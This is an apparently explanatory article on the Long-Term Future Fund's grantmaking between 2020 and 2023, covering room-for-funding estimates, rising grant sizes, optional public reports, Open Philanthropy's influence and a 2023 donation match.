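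Some of these people stayed in the field. Shimi later worked at Conjecture, an AI safety company in London, where he ran an incubator for new alignment researchers. Carauleanu later led research at the company AE Studio on making AI models represent themselves and others in similar ways, an idea close to his original project. John Wentworth, an established independent researcher who received $35,000 in the same round, became a mentor in the training programme MATS. That supports Linsefors' view that people outside organisations can strengthen the field and even ease the shortage of mentors. But these are among the easiest grantees to trace, and it is impossible to know what they would have done without the money.

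### How the bet looks in 2026

There seems to be no public count of how many recipients of transition grants were still working in AI safety a few years later, so nobody can replace the invented success rate of one in ten with a real figure.

Looking back in 2023, Bergal named seven public grantees who stood out, including Miles, the mathematician Vanessa Kosoy and MATS (then called SERI MATS). None of the seven was a newcomer whom the fund had paid to try out research alone. MATS was the only one whose main purpose was to bring new researchers into the field, and it pairs them with experienced researchers as mentors. This is only a hint, because Bergal was giving examples and a beginner's success is less visible than a podcast or a training programme.

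More recent accounts suggest that the shortage of mentors has lasted. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a May 2026 review of writing on hiring from roughly the previous three years, found strong programmes for recruiting young technical researchers but too few senior people who could mentor them. It relies partly on old sources, so it can't settle how large the shortage is. But it counts against Bergal's hope that things would get much better, and against Gleave's forecast that organisations would soon grow faster than the supply of talent, though his seven years run until the end of 2027.

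*AI safety's biggest talent gap isn't researchers*, a post from April 2026, argues that the field lacks people who can plan and carry out projects more than it lacks money or ideas. It also acknowledges that hundreds of people apply for these roles. Both can be true if most applicants lack a skill that employers need. In that case, a grant to study technical AI safety for a year would do less good than it did in 2020, unless the recipient was likely to become a mentor or could run a project.

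People with long careers also find it hard to enter AI safety. *New talent is coming to AI safety* reports on 13 people with an average of 15 years' experience in fields such as law, policy and technology, who described the move as the most complicated career change they had made. *Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026* is a freelancer's account of treating paid work as a side project for six months and still being only hopeful of getting a paid role in AI safety. Those months are also a test of fit, but one that applicants pay for themselves, which is hard without savings.

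## How much money the fund could use, and its place beside larger funders

The fund's spring 2021 grants totaled far more than Bergal had expected a few months earlier. In the December 2020 AMA, a donor asked how much extra money the fund could take before each dollar started to do less good. Her median guess was that it could spend $2 million over the next year without lowering its standards for grants.

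### The $2 million estimate

In the Long-Term Future Fund thread, Bergal based her estimate on past spending of about $1.5 million a year, or $500,000 in each of three rounds. The latest round had also cost about $500,000, but the managers had put off two large decisions, and several good applicants had found money elsewhere just before hearing back. She thought a round might cost $600,000–700,000 if applications stayed this good, which would come to $1.8–2.1 million over three rounds.

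The Long-Term Future Fund's *November 2020* (2020) report describes the round she had in mind. Ten projects received up to $355,000 between them. Outside the round, the managers also gave up to $150,000 to Richard Ngo, a former DeepMind engineer, for a PhD on how far the development of human intelligence resembles that of AI. Applications had tripled since the previous round and good ones had doubled, which the managers attributed largely to better publicity. Adam Gleave was more cautious in the AMA, putting the number of good applications 20–50% above the long-term trend. Bergal's estimate fits his figure, since $600,000–700,000 is 20–40% more than $500,000. Of two other managers who had made their own guesses, one also said $2 million and the other thought slightly more than $1.5 million was likelier.

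The fund had about $315,000 left, too little for one ordinary round. But Bergal's rough guess for donations in 2020 was $1.6 million, and another year like that would have brought the total to about $1.9 million. So the fund needed only slightly more than its usual income. She wanted a bit extra so that the managers could encourage people to apply without worrying about running out of money.

The estimate depended on how the managers decided what to spend. They funded anything above the bar without explicitly considering the bank balance. With $1 million in the bank and $600,000 of good applications, they would spend $600,000 and keep the rest. Bergal said that if donations far exceeded the supply of good applications, the fund would tell donors and might lower the bar after checking with the largest ones.

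Bergal didn't say what would happen if the money ran short, as it later did. By September 2023, the fund's bar for grants depended on how much money it had. In an AMA opened that month by Linch and colleagues, one manager explained that the fund was holding on to grants that met the old bar but not the current, higher one, while it waited for donations or tried to find another funder.

### One round in spring 2021

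On 29 March 2021 Bergal, posting as abergal, wrote that the fund was about to approve $1.5–2 million in a single round. She no longer thought it implausible that the fund would spend $4–8 million that year without lowering its bar for grants. The fund had enough in the bank to pay for the round, so donors must have given at least $1.2 million since early December, about as much as in the first eleven months of 2020.

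The Long-Term Future Fund reported in May that it had made 27 grants since November, worth $1,650,795, and expected to get up to $220,000 of that back. The grants came to more than four-fifths of what Bergal had expected the fund to spend in a year. The new forecast for 2021 was $3–8 million. Two more rounds of about $675,000, which is what she had predicted in December, would bring the total to $3 million. Reaching $8 million would take two rounds almost twice as large as the one the fund had just finished.

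The table compares the spring grants with an average round in 2020, worked out from Bergal's totals for that year.

| | Average round, 2020 | Spring 2021 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications | 70 | 129 | 1.8 times |
| Grants | 11 | 27 | 2.4 times |
| Average grant | $38,000 | $61,000 | 1.6 times |
| Total | $430,000 | $1.65 million | 3.8 times |

### Whether standards had slipped

Bergal herself wrote that recent changes at the fund might have accidentally lowered its standards, although she didn't think they had. When a reader called jackmalde asked her to explain, she replied that the managers had moved their discussions from one shared spreadsheet to a separate document for each grant, and that one manager felt less on top of the grant round as a result. Matt Wage and Helen Toner had also left the team. She saw no particular reason why these changes would lower standards rather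 than raise them.

Her evidence was that she had followed all the grants closely, knew how the old team thought, and in some cases had asked former managers for advice. She believed the old team would have made similar decisions, with too few differences to explain such a large rise in spending. That is a reasonable view, but she was judging her own committee. A better test would have been for Wage and Toner to score some of the applications without knowing the committee's decisions.

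Bergal thought the fund simply had more applications, and that the average one wasn't much better than before. The acceptance rate mostly supports her. At the 2020 rate of 16%, the round's 129 applications would have led to about 21 grants. The fund made 25 from that round, plus two outside it, and a difference of four could easily be chance. Jonas Vollmer pointed out that EA Funds had done much more to promote the round. He also reported that the sister fund for community projects had received twice as many applications as in its previous round and awarded three times as much money. That makes it less likely that the main cause was a change specific to Bergal's committee.

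The size of the grants is more of a problem. Some applicants wanted money for bigger projects or longer periods, but Bergal also saw a marked rise in the salaries people requested. If a researcher asks for twice as much to do the same work, each dollar buys half as much. The donor in the AMA had asked about the return on each dollar, which could have fallen even if the fund kept its standards for projects. Bergal said salaries raised difficult questions about side effects, and she hoped to have a more standard policy by the next round.

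The figures from 2022 fit less well with a constant bar. The fund accepted 30% of applications between March 2022 and March 2023, nearly twice the rate in 2020. Its scoring threshold also seems to have dropped since 2020. The higher acceptance rate may partly reflect better applicants, and it doesn't prove that the extra grants were bad. Bergal wrote in *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* that she had no particular reason to think the quality of the fund's grantmaking had declined.

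### What rejection says about the need for money

The critic xccf thought Bergal defined room for more funding too narrowly. If the fund refuses to pay someone $50 an hour for a project, xccf argued, it must value an hour of that work at less than $50, so the applicant should take a job at that wage and donate the money. If Bergal would be sad to see rejected applicants do this, xccf reasoned, the fund still needed more money.

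Bergal said that many of these applicants could later submit a proposal she would like better. She guessed that some would do more good by earning money to donate, but she couldn't tell which ones from a single application.

xccf's argument also leaves out living costs. Someone who earns $50,000 and lives on $40,000 can donate $10,000, so the real choice is between a year of their work and a much smaller donation. And the fund may turn down a project because it could do harm, which more money wouldn't fix. But xccf was right that "room for more funding" depends on where the managers set the bar. With a lower one, the fund could have used far more than $2 million.

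Some of Bergal's colleagues were already considering larger budgets in December 2020. Asked how he would spend $1 billion, Oliver Habryka guessed that ordinary LTFF grants could take $40 million of it over ten years, or $4 million a year. Vollmer suggested that $15 million a year by 2025 was a plausible goal, though he hadn't yet discussed it with the managers. He wanted those grants to do significantly more good per dollar than the last dollar Open Philanthropy spent.

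### Small grants beside a large funder

The Long-Term Future Fund (2020) had said in its September report that its niche was funding individual researchers and small projects, because donors can't easily do this themselves and large grantmakers such as Open Philanthropy were less active in small grants.

A reader of the AMA asked why all but one of the November grants had gone to individuals. Habryka replied that Open Philanthropy very rarely made grants below about $300,000. Many donors also avoided individuals and new groups because gifts to anyone without charity status usually weren't tax-deductible, but CEA had a way to make such grants. He thought much more of the LTFF's money would have gone to established organisations if Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), another longtermist grantmaker, hadn't existed. Gleave added that AI safety organisations could take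 on new people only slowly.

In a one-sentence reply, Bergal agreed with both colleagues and said that part of the fund's work was to bridge the gap while organisations grew. The figures and most of the reasoning therefore come from her colleagues.

The next grants, made in spring 2021, fit what Habryka said. Six organisations and training programmes together received $413,000, a quarter of the total, but none of the 27 grants reached $300,000. The largest was $250,000 for Amon Elders's PhD.

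The fund also had a practical reason to stay small. Habryka said it didn't have enough staff time to check whether an organisation deserved $1 million a year, or even $500,000. He wanted it to work more like a venture capital firm, backing projects early and leaving established ones to others. A colleague was more hopeful, and suggested a separate team or even a separate fund for large grants.

Ozzie Gooen saw a drawback in relying on others to take over. He wrote that with only one large funder in the field, founders had to build organisations that worked well when small, because they couldn't count on money to grow. He had made that choice himself. Gleave agreed that having several large funders would help.

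A small funder also has to consider why people apply to it. Gleave wrote in the Long-Term Future Fund's May report that most PhD students he would want to support could easily get money elsewhere, so those who applied were disproportionately people whom other funders had rejected. He was less concerned about this with Elders, because Elders was ineligible for most of the usual funding sources.

### Asking other funders for money

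On 10 April 2021, a reader asked why Open Philanthropy didn't give the fund $1 million a year. Bergal replied that the LTFF would probably approach larger funders if it stayed short of money, and that it had just applied to SFF for about $1 million. The May report put the request at $1–1.5 million.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) advises wealthy donors, including the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, on grants. Its *SFF-2020-H2 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2020) names Habryka as one of six people who advised on grants in the previous round. They used a spreadsheet of "marginal value functions", which set out how much good each extra dollar would do. The donor in the AMA had asked the same thing about the LTFF.

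The two funders also shared costs. In spring 2021 the LTFF gave $200,000 to David Krueger, who was starting an AI safety lab at the University of Cambridge. It agreed with SFF that the first $120,000 of any SFF grant to him would go back to the LTFF. If SFF gave $150,000, for example, the lab would get only $30,000 more, and the LTFF's cost would fall to $80,000, leaving it more money for other projects.

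Bergal later addressed a similar case, in which someone suggested that Open Philanthropy had cut its support for a project when other money arrived. Commenting as abergal, she said she didn't know which project this was, but agreed that a funder shouldn't fully offset another grantmaker's money after agreeing to support something. In the LTFF and SFF's case, the two funders had settled their terms beforehand.

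### Grants without public reports

By the end of 2021, Bergal had a broader aim for the fund, writing in a comment on her abergal profile that she wanted it to become "a good default funding source for individuals and new organizations". This aim was one reason for making public reports optional.

That November, Bergal and Vollmer announced the change in *Public reports are now optional for EA Funds grantees* (abergal and Jonas_, 2021). They told individuals and new organisations that asking for privacy would very rarely affect their chances of funding, though it might slightly reduce the chances of established organisations. If the managers were uncomfortable making a private grant with EA Funds' money, they might ask to send the application to private donors instead.

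A reader, DevonFritz, objected to the loss of transparency. Bergal replied that several people had told her they weren't applying because of the reports. An applicant might worry about future employers, or not want it widely known that they had asked for help with their mental health. She thought the benefits of funding more people outweighed that loss.

As a compromise, DevonFritz suggested that the fund could publish its total spending on categories such as mental health support, without naming anyone. Donors who doubted that such grants improve the long-term future could then decide whether to give. Bergal liked the idea, but thought grantees should be able to opt out of even these broad categories.

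She had a strong argument for hiding names, but a weaker one for hiding totals. If 20 people share a category, the total reveals almost nothing about any of them. The total for a category with only one person could identify that person, but the fund could merge that category with another.

Caleb Parikh, who took over EA Funds in 2022, told worried donors that private grants went to private funders, and that EA Funds was mostly for people happy to rely on its managers' judgment. RobertJones pointed out that Giving What We Can, which encourages people to donate, was recommending such funds to "most people", who could not assess the managers.

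Bergal disclosed in *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* that 11% of the money the fund recommended between January 2022 and April 2023 went to grants it didn't report publicly. That is at least $1 million, since the fund awarded $9.1 million in one year of that period alone. She acknowledged that she had prioritized making more good grants over sharing the managers' reasoning, and said there was room to disagree. Outsiders also had less information for judging whether standards had slipped, at the time the fund was growing fastest.

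### Two jobs and a matching offer

Bergal joined Open Philanthropy in April 2021, two months after she became chair of the LTFF, according to EA Funds. She worked for the fund as a volunteer. In February 2022 Open Philanthropy made a sizable grant to EA Funds, and by 2023 it was funding a substantial part of the LTFF's budget and all of EA Funds' operations. Claire Zabel, who supervised Bergal at Open Philanthropy, also sat on the board of the charity that housed EA Funds and regularly advised Parikh.

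This arrangement gave Open Philanthropy a lot of influence over a supposedly separate fund. Rebecca Kagan, a former manager with a policy background, wrote in a comment on Bergal's 2023 essay that the managers had tended to rely on Open Philanthropy's opinion of people and organisations. She said large grants to ambitious new organisations were especially hard to assess because they took so much time. By her account, the grants that overworked part-time managers could handle were the small ones, which Habryka had presented as a niche in 2020.

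Bergal's second job helped applicants less than they might have hoped. One manager said in the 2023 AMA that Open Philanthropy didn't want to commit to assessing good applications the LTFF couldn't afford to fund. Another manager thought some of the fund's problems came from Bergal's uncertainty about which of her two jobs did more good.

In the thread opened by Linch and colleagues, a reader asked why Open Philanthropy didn't fund the LTFF's best unfunded projects directly. Bergal, speaking for herself, estimated that only about 10% of the LTFF's stronger applicants had also applied to Open Philanthropy. She guessed that the best projects were mostly in AI safety research. Open Philanthropy had no open application process for that field, and only one person there worked full-time on technical AI safety grants. She warned readers not to assume that a project was poor value just because Open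 Philanthropy hadn't funded it.

EA Funds announced in August 2023 that it would become more independent. Bergal and the chair of the sister fund would step down, and Parikh would stop meeting Zabel for advice. For six months, Open Philanthropy would give the LTFF $2 for every $1 from other donors, up to $3.5 million. Zabel wanted the fund to depend less on her organisation's opinion of it.

Parikh believed the LTFF could spend $1 million a month on projects above its bar. He expected donors to give $120,000 a month, which the match would turn into $360,000. He calculated that another $213,000 a month in donations, also matched, would cover the rest. But donations would then total about $2 million over six months, and matching them in full would cost Open Philanthropy $4 million, more than its limit. Because of that limit, the fund needed $2.5 million from donors to reach $6 million for the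 six months.

It came fairly close. By 21 December, about four months later, donors had used up the match, so they must have given at least $1.75 million. That is about $440,000 a month, more than three times what Parikh had expected. With Open Philanthropy's share, the total came to $5.25 million.

### The fund after Bergal

In *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund*, Bergal accepted a fair share of the blame for the slow replies that came with the fund's growth. The median wait was 29 days between January 2022 and April 2023, but a few applicants waited far longer. Bringing in weaker managers hadn't helped, because she had to check more of their work. She later suggested going back to fixed rounds if the fund couldn't hire full-time staff, above all a full-time chair.

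The fund never reached the size Vollmer had hoped for. It awarded about $10 million in 2022. The Manifold prediction market question *How many USD will the Long Term Future Fund (LTFF) pay out* puts the 2024 total at $5.5 million, based on the fund's website, which is still almost three times Bergal's December 2020 estimate. The fund has since closed, and Open Philanthropy changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025.

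Bergal wrote in 2023 that other funders might gradually take over the LTFF's niche, which she would consider a good outcome. Her experience at the LTFF had already led her to push her team at Open Philanthropy to make grants faster. One of the later posts on her abergal profile is about Open Philanthropy's own programme to fund people changing careers. The LTFF was making grants of this kind in 2020, partly because larger funders weren't.
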